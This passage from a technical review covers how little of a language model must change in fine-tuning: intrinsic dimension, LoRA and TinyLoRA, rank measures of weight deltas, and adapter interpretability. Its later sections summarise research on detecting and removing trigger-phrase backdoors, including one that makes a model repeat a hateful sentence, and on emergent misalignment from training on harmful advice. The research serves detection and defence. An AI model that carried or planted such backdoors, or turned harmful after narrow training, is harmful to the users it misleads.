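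Their main models were BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that learn in pretraining to fill in missing words. One task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same, with about 3,700 training examples, and the other was to judge whether two questions mean the same, with about 363,000. For the largest model, a full matrix P with 1,000 columns would have taken up 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random transformation that a computer can apply without storing it. In a second version, they used some of the d numbers to set the overall strength of the change in each layer. These are the dimensions at which the models reached 90% of full performance:

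| Model | Sentences, plain version | Sentences, with layer strengths | Questions, plain version | Questions, with layer strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has 355 million weights, but training only 207 numbers was enough for the sentence task. Anyone who has the pretrained model and can regenerate the same random directions can store the new skill in less than a kilobyte.

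However, a model can reach 90% of full performance with less than 90% of the improvement that full fine-tuning makes over guessing. For example, if full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy on a yes-or-no task, the threshold is 76.5%. If guessing gives 50%, a model can reach the threshold by gaining 26.5 of the 35 percentage points that full fine-tuning gains, or about three quarters.

Pretraining lowers the dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the dimension for six tasks every 10,000 updates. It fell steadily, although pretraining involved none of these tasks, and was consistently higher for harder tasks. Larger models also tended to have lower dimensions, but this trend is less certain because the team compared existing models that differed in more than size. In the plain version of the sentence task, BERT-Large required more directions than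 BERT-Base.

They interpret the dimension as a description length, the amount of information needed to specify the task given the pretrained model. A better model leaves less to specify. A low dimension therefore depends on both the task and the model, and doesn't mean that judging whether two sentences match is a simple skill.

### From few directions to low rank

Hu and colleagues took the idea for LoRA from these two papers. They reasoned that if models can learn in so few dimensions, the change to each weight matrix might also have a low "intrinsic rank". They then found that a rank of one or two, out of a possible 12,288, can be enough to fine-tune GPT-3.

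This was a new hypothesis, since a low intrinsic dimension does not imply a low rank. A random direction in the space of all the weights contains a random matrix for each of the model's weight matrices. A random matrix almost always has full rank, so ΔW would normally have full rank even with d = 1. Conversely, even a rank-one LoRA has thousands of adjustable numbers for each large matrix. These experiments also don't show what rank an unrestricted weight delta has.

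### TinyLoRA

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, combined low rank with random directions. In this context, a parameter is any number that training adjusts, so the 13 parameters are not 13 of the model's own weights. Their method, TinyLoRA, reduces the number of parameters in steps:

1. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W by W + BA and trains both thin matrices. Even at rank one, this takes about three million parameters for a Llama model with eight billion weights.
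2. An existing variant called LoRA-XS splits W itself into the rank-one pieces described in the first section and keeps the r pieces with the largest singular values, written UΣVᵀ. The new matrix is W + UΣRVᵀ, and training adjusts only R, which has r rows and r columns. The change can only recombine the directions in which the pretrained matrix already acts most strongly.
3. TinyLoRA replaces R by a weighted sum of fixed random matrices P₁, …, P_u and trains only the weights v₁, …, v_u of this sum:

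W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

4. Several matrices in the model share the same v. Without sharing, a model with 80 layers and seven such matrices in each would need at least 560 parameters. If all of them share, a single one is enough.

The main experiments used r = 2. When u = 1, the change to a matrix is v₁UΣP₁Vᵀ. Everything except v₁ is fixed before training, so training can only scale this change or reverse its sign. The change still affects nearly every entry of the matrix, and with sharing it affects many matrices at once. The directions are less arbitrary than those of Li and colleagues, because U, Σ and V come from the pretrained weights. The 13 parameters are therefore not directly comparable with RoBERTa's 207.

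Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that already follows instructions, on the school-level math word problems in GSM8K. They used RL with a reward for correct final answers and compared it with supervised fine-tuning on example solutions. For each update size, they tried several learning rates and chose the best.

| Trained parameters | RL | Supervised fine-tuning |
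|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

In the 16-bit format bf16, the 13 parameters take up 26 bytes. Training a single parameter raised accuracy by four percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters, and Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

The size of the improvement depends on the untrained model's score, for which the paper gives two values. In the experiments on harder mathematics, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure Morris and colleagues took from earlier work with a different setup. Training 13 parameters brings it to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. By the 90% convention of Li and colleagues, the intrinsic dimension would then be zero, because 88.2% is already more than 90% of the fully trained model's 91.7%. If an unchanged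 model can score either 76% or 88%, much of the 15-point gain may come from adapting to the prompt and the expected answer format.

The results on harder problems are therefore more informative. For these, the researchers trained the model by RL on about 8,500 difficult problems and tested it on six collections, including competition problems from MATH500 and AIME 2024:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of all six |
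|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 16.7% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

With 13 parameters, the model gained about two thirds of the average improvement from full fine-tuning, and with 196 it gained 87%. Such small updates worked less well for a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, which gained 29% of the improvement with 196 parameters and 70% with 392.

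The researchers found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama-3 models to reach the same performance. On GSM8K, a Llama model reached 85% with 500 parameters and barely improved with fewer than five. With 100 parameters, a small Llama model reached 60% and a Qwen model of similar size reached 74%, though these are final scores, so part of the gap may come from different starting points. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer parameters to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning, which matches the earlier trend in BERT and RoBERTa.

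### Why RL needs fewer parameters

Morris and colleagues attribute the advantage of RL to the amount of information in the training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model must predict every word of the example solution. Some of these words matter for getting the right answer and others reflect the writer's habits, but nothing in the data shows which are which. In RL, the only new information is whether each of the model's own solutions is correct, so k attempts at a problem provide at most k bits.

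On GSM8K, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three rounds, so it received at most 90,000 bits of information from its rewards. Thirteen bf16 parameters can store only 208 bits. If training them produces most of the improvement, then most of the rewards added nothing new, which is plausible if every problem calls for much the same adjustment.

But RL and supervised fine-tuning also differ in where the solutions come from. In the supervised runs, the model imitated text it had not produced, and Morris and colleagues note that training on its own outputs might work differently. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, provide evidence that the source matters. They first used RL to train a teacher, a version of Qwen3.5-4B with an ordinary LoRA. A second copy of the model, restricted to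 TinyLoRA, then generated its own answers and was trained on the teacher's scores for each word. After the same number of training steps on mathematics, this copy received 10% higher rewards on average than a TinyLoRA model trained directly with RL.

A judgement on every word contains far more information than a single reward for the whole answer. If the amount of information were the main obstacle, the copy should have done worse than direct RL. Its success suggests that a model can learn from a detailed signal through a small update, as long as it generates the text itself. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhu and colleagues used a larger version of TinyLoRA than the 13-parameter one.

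The small updates kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy in programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, as well as in mathematics.

### What a low dimension does not show

If random directions are enough, they cannot be used to find where a skill is. In the toy problem, changing one weight in each of the ten groups would also produce the required sums, and any of the 100¹⁰ ways to choose those weights would work. The 10 therefore counts the conditions to be met rather than the places that matter.

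The same holds for real models. If two researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on the sentence task, each in their own 207 random directions, then even if both weight deltas produced the same skill, their cosine would be very close to zero, because random directions in so large a space are nearly orthogonal.

A successful random-subspace update passes the sufficiency test, as any whole weight delta does, but it fails the comparison with a random part because it is itself a random part, and another would work equally well. *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* (2026), which applies the method to networks that predict material properties, likewise states that the method measures how many degrees of freedom training needs and does not identify a subset of weights.

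TinyLoRA is a partial exception, because its changes stay within the main directions of the pretrained matrices. The researchers imposed this restriction on every matrix they adapted, so the result shows that those directions are enough for the skill, but other directions might work too.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result for parameters chosen at random. Training only 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance difference between a pretrained and a fully fine-tuned model, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A researcher who had chosen such a set for theoretical reasons, without trying a random set for comparison, could easily have concluded that the skill was located in those parameters.

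### Eliciting a skill or teaching one

The 13 trained parameters take up 26 bytes, about as much as a short phrase of plain text. That is too little to hold the rules of arithmetic, and nobody chose the random matrices with arithmetic in mind, so the rules must already be in the pretrained weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

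Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model has learned. Before training on each example, they record how surprising the correct answer is to the model, in bits. An answer to which the model gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth costs three. If ℓᵢ is the cost of example i and L is the average cost of new examples after training, the excess description length is

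(ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

Suppose encoding the first answer takes three bits, and encoding each later answer, including those for new examples after training, takes one. The total above that one-bit level is two bits, because a single example was enough. If the bits per answer had instead fallen slowly from three to one over 10,000 examples, the total would have been thousands of bits. Donoway and colleagues associate the first pattern with eliciting a skill and the second with teaching one. For example, a model asked for 2 + 2 might answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of answer is wanted. The researchers also warn that learning the expected format can look like a rapid gain in ability.

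*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real language models and finds that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In controlled experiments, the researchers varied whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand and found that the pattern depended on it. These experiments are therefore better evidence for the distinction between eliciting and teaching than a small parameter count alone.

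Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, found a limit to small updates. They used RL on a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. Full fine-tuning raised its average score on mathematics from 40.5% to 44.9%, and ordinary LoRA raised it to 42.5%. Training only scaling factors, with random matrices held fixed, raised it to only 40.7%. Perhaps the earlier training had already brought out whatever a small update could elicit. However, Yin and colleagues used the same settings for all methods, while Morris and colleagues searched for the best learning rate at each size, so the learning rate may have been too low for the small updates.

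Fine-tuning could also be eliciting memorized answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, and its math version did so in 54.6%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. None of the three models reproduced any problem this way from a collection released after Qwen2.5. Qwen's pretraining data evidently included many of the MATH500 problems, and there were similar signs for the AIME 2024 competition problems.

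This could explain why Qwen needs so few parameters and Llama needs more, as Morris and colleagues mention. All their test problems predate the release of Qwen2.5. But Wu and colleagues do not report these completion rates for GSM8K, the source of the best-known 13-parameter result, so prior exposure remains possible there but without direct evidence.

Wu and colleagues also found that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500, but not Llama's. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved Qwen, and they raised its performance above what it had previously achieved with 16 attempts per problem. RL can therefore do more than recover memorised answers, but these experiments used larger updates than TinyLoRA's.

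Zhu and colleagues give a different kind of evidence against memorisation. An update that fits into few bits can take only a limited number of values, so a high score on many training problems is unlikely to be luck. From this they calculated minimum accuracies on new problems of the same kind, which hold with 95% confidence and exceed the untrained model's accuracy by 9–51%. The updates cannot be lists of answers. Zhu and colleagues call this a new capability, but the calculation would give the same result if the model already had the skill and did not use it.

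For GSM8K, the evidence favors elicitation over teaching, if only because the model already solved at least three quarters of the problems before fine-tuning. The rise from 3.3% to 16.0% on AIME 2024 is harder to judge because the test has only 30 problems, and some of them may have been in Qwen's training data. A small change might also lead the model to combine abilities it had never used together, and whether that counts as eliciting or teaching depends partly on how the terms are defined.

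### The form of the reasoning

The measured dimension also depends on how the training examples present the solution. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Gemma-3 models on the same GSM8K problems with 14 kinds of solution. Some gave only the answer, others explained the steps in words, and others were computer programs. Prasad and colleagues trained LoRAs of different sizes, instead of using random directions, and recorded the smallest one that reached a fixed accuracy on the training problems. Their numbers are therefore much larger than those of Morris and colleagues and comparable only with each other.

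These are some of the results for the model with four billion weights. The last column is an average over GSM8K and five harder variants of it:

| Form of the solution | Smallest sufficient LoRA, in millions of parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 | 7.2% |
| Very short, mostly equations | 533 | 22.1% |
| One or two sentences | 3.9 | 32.6% |
| Full explanation | 2.1 | 42.0% |
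| Program that a computer then runs | 1.5 | 46.2% |

The first number is larger than the model's parameter count because a full-rank LoRA has two matrices for every one it changes. Across all 14 forms, accuracy tended to be higher when the dimension was smaller, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for this model and 0.75 for one with a billion weights. Solution length predicted accuracy much less well. When Prasad and colleagues replaced half of the one- or two-sentence solutions with wrong ones, the dimension rose from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion.

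The problems were the same throughout, so how much a model must learn to solve GSM8K depends on the form its answers take. A written explanation divides the problem into steps that the model can mostly do already, whereas a bare answer requires it to do them all at once. Running a program also leaves the model less to learn, because the calculation happens outside the network.

More explanation is not always better. A smaller experiment compared four forms on rotating a coloured cube, continuing a number sequence and counting rectangles. Bare answers had the lowest dimension, 0.4 million parameters, and the highest accuracy, while full explanations had a dimension of 3.9 million and the lowest accuracy.

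## The rank and main directions of a weight delta

Suppose ΔW has 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 1. All of them are above 1% of the largest, so counting with that threshold gives a rank of 100. The stable rank is (10² + 99 × 1²) / 10², or about 2. The count includes every direction in which ΔW has a noticeable effect, while the stable rank depends mainly on how much larger the top singular value is than the others.

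Three other common measures fall between these two. Most of the five use the energy of a direction, which is its squared singular value. If pᵢ is direction i's share of the total energy, the stable rank is simply 1/p₁. This table applies all five measures to the example and to a matrix with 100 equal singular values:

| Measure | Definition | One 10 and 99 ones | 100 equal values |
|---|---|---|---|
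| Threshold count | Number of singular values of at least 1% of the largest | 100 | 100 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ | 88 | 100 |
| Energy rank | Fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 81 | 90 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σpᵢ² | 3.9 | 100 |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 2.0 | 100 |

The choice of measure can therefore decide the conclusion. Altaf (2026) points out in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* that researchers who called weight deltas "high rank" or "nearly full-rank" had used measures that count directions.

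### Comparing a weight delta with noise

A rank also needs something to compare it with, because even a matrix of random numbers has unequal singular values. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, the stable rank is close to

mn / (√m + √n)².

For a 100 × 100 matrix this is 25, so a stable rank of 25 would not suggest that training had favoured certain directions.

Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words in scrambled order. The amount of text and the optimizer settings were the same each time. For the noise baseline, Altaf used the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, before any training. These are the results for the Qwen model, averaged over 168 matrices, with each rank given as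 a fraction of the highest possible one:

| Matrix | Threshold count | Energy rank | Stable rank | Energy in the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta from instructions | 0.973 | 0.541 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Delta from Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.531 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Delta from Python code | 0.975 | 0.543 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Delta from scrambled text | 0.941 | 0.440 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| Delta from real preferences | 0.966 | 0.536 | 0.053 | 5.8% |
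| Delta from half-swapped preferences | 0.967 | 0.537 | 0.055 | 5.7% |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.590 | 0.178 | 2.2% |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.716 | 0.436 | 0.6% |

The delta from instructions has a stable rank 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Its spectrum resembles the example with one 10 and 99 ones, though it is less extreme. A few directions are strong, and a long tail of weak ones still holds most of the energy. The threshold count shows a much smaller difference, with the delta at 97% of full rank and noise at 99.6%, and Altaf at first concluded from this that fine-tuning looks almost random. The threshold is also arbitrary. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value moves the delta's count from 2% below noise to 18% below.

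The pattern holds in thirteen pairs of released models with up to eight billion weights. Their threshold counts are between 91% and 99%, while their stable ranks are 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of noise. In three of the pairs, bf16 rounding may account for much of the threshold count.

However, a low stable rank doesn't show that a matrix is the result of fine-tuning, let alone that it contains a particular skill. Pretrained weights also differ from noise, and so does the difference between two unrelated models. Altaf discovered this when comparing a released version of OLMo 2 1B with what looked like its base model. The cosine between their weights was 0.00, so the two had not started from the same initialisation. The stable rank of their difference was still 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the delta from the true base model and 0.336 for noise.

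### Is the spectrum specific to what the model learned?

In Qwen, the deltas from training on instructions, Wikipedia and code had almost the same stable rank. In SmolLM2, the stable rank was 0.025 for instructions, 0.020 for Wikipedia and 0.034 for code. Repeating these runs with another random seed and another sample of the data changed the values by at most 0.0003. But the value for instructions was between the other two, so a researcher could not recognise instruction training by its stable rank.

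Scrambled text gave the most concentrated delta in both models, although it contains little to learn beyond how often words occur. In SmolLM2, a single direction held 21% of the delta's energy. Altaf tested whether this was because the training mainly pushes the model towards frequent words. In the later layers, the top directions of the deltas from instructions and code also lined up with word frequency, so such a push does not explain why scrambled text is different.

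The two deltas from preference training are a more direct test. Altaf trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. For a control, Altaf swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the same pairs, so that on balance there was no preference to learn. On about 190 new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time, and the control 51%. The two deltas had nearly the same stable rank (0.053 and 0.055) and nearly the same size.

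Altaf compared the runs' main directions by taking the 16 output directions with the largest singular values in each matrix and computing the subspace overlap that Momentè and colleagues used for games. The overlap was 0.27 between the real and the half-swapped run, about the same as the 0.28 between two runs on real preferences with different seeds. So learning the preferences had almost no effect on either the spectrum or the main directions.

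This result is limited because the model learned the preferences only weakly, Altaf ran the experiment on only one small model, and the control shares the correct half of its labels with the real run. The measurements also don't depend on the sign of ΔW, since reversing it changes neither the singular values of ΔW nor the subspaces its directions span. Two models could therefore have the same stable rank and an overlap of 1 even if one had learned to favour the better answers and the other the worse ones.

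The directions did depend on the kind of text:

| Pair of deltas | Overlap in Qwen | Overlap in SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of text, different seed and sample | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
| Two of instructions, Wikipedia and code | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Random directions | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In SmolLM2, changing the kind of text removed most of the overlap between the deltas' main directions, though the stable ranks stayed within 0.014 of each other. The main directions are therefore a better indicator of the training data than the rank is. The effect was smaller in Qwen, where deltas from different kinds of text kept most of the overlap found between two runs on the same kind.

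### The same singular values in random directions

Some researchers have measured the rank of the whole weight matrix W instead of ΔW. *Timber* (2025) reported that the effective rank of W hardly changes between a base model and the assistant made from it, and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf compared the real weight delta of Qwen3-0.6B with random ones of the same size in every matrix. The test was GSM8K, the collection of school-level word problems:

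| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Change in the effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% | – |
| Base model plus random delta (first of two draws) | 4.1% | 0.50% |
| Base model plus delta with the real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Assistant (base model plus real delta) | 64.5% | 0.13% |

A second random draw gave 4.8%. Many of the damaged models' answers ran to the length limit, but even among the answers they finished, only 7–8% were right, compared with 63% for the base model. The effective rank of W changed by at most half a percent, whether the change to the weights ruined the model or turned it into an assistant. This is because ΔW can move each singular value of W by at most ΔW's own largest singular value, so a small ΔW leaves the largest singular values of W almost unchanged. The effective rank of W therefore cannot show whether post-training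 is superficial.

The third row matters more for finding a skill. Its delta has exactly the same singular values as the real one, so all five measures give the same result for both. The real delta must therefore be useful because of its directions, which no measure of rank depends on. Altaf tested only one model and one task, but one counterexample is enough to show that a suitable spectrum does not guarantee a working model.

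The strongest directions of ΔW may hold the skill, with the weaker ones a by-product. *Timber* proposed keeping as many of the strongest directions as ΔW's effective rank and shrinking the others. In Qwen3-0.6B, the effective rank is so high that this keeps 83% of the directions and 98.9% of the energy. Deleting the rest had no measurable effect on accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems. Altaf then used the stable rank as the cutoff, which deleted 59% of the energy, and accuracy fell from 63.4% to 59.3%.

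*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) assumes that a weight delta consists of a low-rank part that serves the task and a remainder that behaves like random noise. Altaf's results are compatible with this for the very weakest directions. But deleting everything below the stable-rank cutoff lowered accuracy, which should not have happened if all of it were noise. The drop was small, but this does not show that the strong directions contain the skill, because the base model could already solve more than half of these problems.

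Shrinking the whole delta by about a quarter worked better than either cutoff and raised accuracy across all 1,319 problems from 62.3% to 65.8%. A similar change seemed to lower accuracy on a harder set of 198 science questions, from 25.9% to 22.9%, but with so few questions the drop could be chance. How strongly the delta was applied therefore mattered more than which directions were kept, as is often the case with task vectors.

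### Strong directions as detectors

Individual directions can be informative even though the spectrum as a whole is not. Zhong and Raghunathan give a simple case in which fine-tuning produces one strong direction. When gradient descent trains a layer on the activation a, it changes W by a multiple of gaᵀ, where g lists how the error responds to each of the layer's outputs. If every step uses the same activation, the changes add up to

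ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + …)aᵀ,

where η is the learning rate. This matrix has rank one, however many steps the training takes. Real training uses many different activations, but those that share a component, such as the effect of a repeated secret phrase, would reinforce each other in the same way.

To look for such effects, Zhong and Raghunathan took the 20 strongest output directions of ΔW for each of two matrices per layer. They ran the model on ordinary conversations and recorded the lowest and highest cosine between its activations and each direction. They then flagged any conversation that fell outside the recorded range for any direction. If n − 1 ordinary conversations have set the range, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new low and a 1/n chance of setting a new high for each direction, so with t directions the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n.

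They applied the method to models with backdoors. In models with all weights fine-tuned, it flagged 100% of conversations containing the secret phrase for two kinds of backdoor and 93% for a third. In five models that others had poisoned through RL, it flagged an average of 99.8%. False alarms stayed below 1%. The weakest result was 67%, for a LoRA backdoor that responded to any of three phrases. Two of these, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appear in ordinary conversations, but replacing them with invented words raised the rate only to 70%.

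The directions also helped with models that developers had trained to forget some of their knowledge. Training one model to forget hazardous biology lowered its score on a test of that subject from 63.7% to 31.2%. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from its activations, the score rose to 56.2%, and its general knowledge score stayed at about 57%. This is a necessity test with a specificity check. Removing the directions undid most of the effect of fine-tuning and preserved other abilities. To recover this much, they had to set the detector so that it raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary conversations. The approach failed on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, which mentioned the books again after the intervention but attributed them to the wrong author.

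Detection sometimes works well without the weight delta. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

Telling what a model has learned is harder without knowing what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the assistants OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They then had another language model describe, in at most ten words, what the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction had in common. Emojis appeared in the descriptions of 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. In a separate test of 50 prompts, Qwen also used emojis most often, in 50% of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

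Other topics left no such trace. Political content makes up roughly 2–4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of its directions had a description mentioning politics. Mathematics makes up 5–8% of the data, yet only 1.5% of the directions had a mathematical description. The researchers suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour much, since OLMo solves only 8.5% of GSM8K problems. This is plausible for mathematics, but it also means that the strong directions don't cover everything in the training data.

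A direction can also look more specific than it is when judged only by its most extreme conversation. For one direction in Llama, that conversation was about Chinese politics, which suggests a political direction. Of the other nine conversations sampled, one was also about Chinese politics, and the rest were about programming, Japanese grammar and the First World War.

### Adapters with one direction per matrix

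Instead of searching a full weight delta for important directions, researchers can allow the model only one direction per matrix. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They compared full fine-tuning with a rank-one LoRA on every attention matrix, which moves information between positions in the text, and every feed-forward matrix, which processes each position separately:

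| Test | Before training | Rank-one LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The adapter has less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model has weights. Since models can also learn in random directions, this does not show that the adapter found the only suitable ones. Its advantage is that it is easy to observe. If the adapter for one matrix is baᵀ and the incoming activation is x, then

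ΔWx = (a · x)b.

The number a · x determines how strongly the adapter acts at that point in the text. The whole adapter gives 448 such numbers for each piece of text, and Ward and colleagues looked for the passages in which each was largest. One was largest on the word "Wait", which such models often write when they begin to reconsider a step. Another was largest on single-letter variables and exponents.

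In an automatic rating, 22% of the 448 numbers had a clear single meaning, about the same share as for ordinary neurons in the feed-forward layers. The numbers responded more often than those neurons to mathematical symbols, answers and words that guide an argument. Ward and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the 448 numbers as about 2,000 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of these features, 62% were rated as having a clear single meaning.

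These findings show when a direction is active, but not that it causes the reasoning. Switching off the adapter in the attention matrices lowered performance, but the model still did better than before training. Switching it off in the feed-forward matrices did far more damage, and on one test the model did worse than before training. Both results are about large groups of directions. When the researchers instead added single directions to the activations, they needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see a clear effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait" over and over. They consider these tests inconclusive, and they studied only one model.

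### Why the coordinates of larger adapters are arbitrary

With a rank above one, it is tempting to read each row of A as something the adapter detects and the matching column of B as its response. But the same ΔW has infinitely many such descriptions. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA).

Take an adapter of rank two in which the row a₁ responds to digits and the row a₂ to questions, with responses b₁ and b₂. Its delta is b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ. Exactly the same matrix is

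b₁(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ + (b₂ − b₁)a₂ᵀ.

In this version, the first row responds to both digits and questions, and the second response has changed too. The model behaves identically, so experiments on its outputs can't show which description is right. With rank one, M is a single number, so only the scale and sign can vary.

Using the singular vectors of BA avoids the problem, as long as the singular values differ, because these vectors depend only on the product. However, singular vectors must be at right angles to each other, and the model's own features may not be, so the two may not match.

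*Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the ambiguity by changing the adapter. Its method, TopKLoRA, computes Ax, sets negative entries to zero, and keeps only the k largest of the rest before multiplying by B. Mixing two rows of A would change which entries are kept, and therefore the output. Only reordering the components or rescaling them all by the same positive factor leaves the adapter's behaviour the same.

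They then ran all four tests on it. They trained models to follow instructions and also to repeat a fixed hateful sentence whenever a trigger phrase was present. In each adapter they looked for a set of components that was both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. For comparison, they removed a random set of the same size. These are the median results for a model with two billion weights, gemma-2-2b:

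| Adapter | Layers with an adapter | Size of the set | Backdoor still works after removing a random set | Instruction-following retained after removing the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 1 | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 9 | 69% | 0% | 28% |
| Ordinary LoRA | All 26 | 41% | 80% | 102% |
| TopKLoRA | 1 | 22% | 97% | 12% |
| TopKLoRA | 9 | 7% | 100% | 98% |
| TopKLoRA | All 26 | 3% | 100% | 103% |

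In the first two rows, the set fails the comparison with a random part because it is so large that removing any set of that size disables the backdoor. Masiak and colleagues compared ordinary LoRAs with TopKLoRAs in two models, using the same three choices of layers in each. Removing a random set disabled the backdoor in five of the six groups of ordinary LoRAs, but only one of the six groups of TopKLoRAs. They could remove the backdoor from TopKLoRAs with nine or more layers with almost no loss in instruction-following.

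To check the search, they built models in which they knew where the backdoor was, by letting examples of the backdoor change only certain components of each adapter during training. When these components made up 12.5% of the adapter, a median of 98% of the set that the search found lay among them. Even in these models, several different sets could produce the backdoor, including some that were partly outside the planted components, much like groups A and B in the Roman numeral example.

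Masiak and colleagues imposed sparsity on the adapter, as an ordinary LoRA imposes low rank. Their results show that a model can learn a backdoor in a form that researchers can find and remove, but not that ordinary fine-tuning stores it that way. The search requires pairs of prompts with and without the trigger phrase, so whoever runs it must already know the phrase.

### Turning points in adapter space

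A direction that represents a behaviour might change abruptly when the model acquires that behaviour. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported such a "phase transition" in rank-one adapters trained on harmful advice in a narrow field. Models trained this way tend to give harmful answers to unrelated questions too, which is called emergent misalignment.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice, and then alternated between risky and safe advice. If v(t) is a vector of the adapter after t training steps, they computed the cosine between

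v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t).

On a straight path these two differences point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1. If the path reverses direction, the cosine is 1.

The path of the vector was not a reliable sign of the model's behaviour. The cosine rose sharply after about 200 steps of the first phase, but the share of harmful answers did not change at the same time. In the later phases, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the advice was risky or safe. The ambiguity described above cannot explain this, because the adapter had rank one.

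As few as 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and further risky advice then had little effect. Rao and colleagues traced this to the length of the examples, since the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. They tested one base model and measured its behaviour with only eight questions, sampled 50 times each, so phase transitions may still be informative in other settings.

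### Why LoRA and full fine-tuning leave different spectra

The directions found in an adapter may also differ from those that full fine-tuning would have used. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of W(after) with those of W(before). They call a singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if

cos(y, xᵢ) < ε for every singular vector xᵢ of the pretrained matrix,

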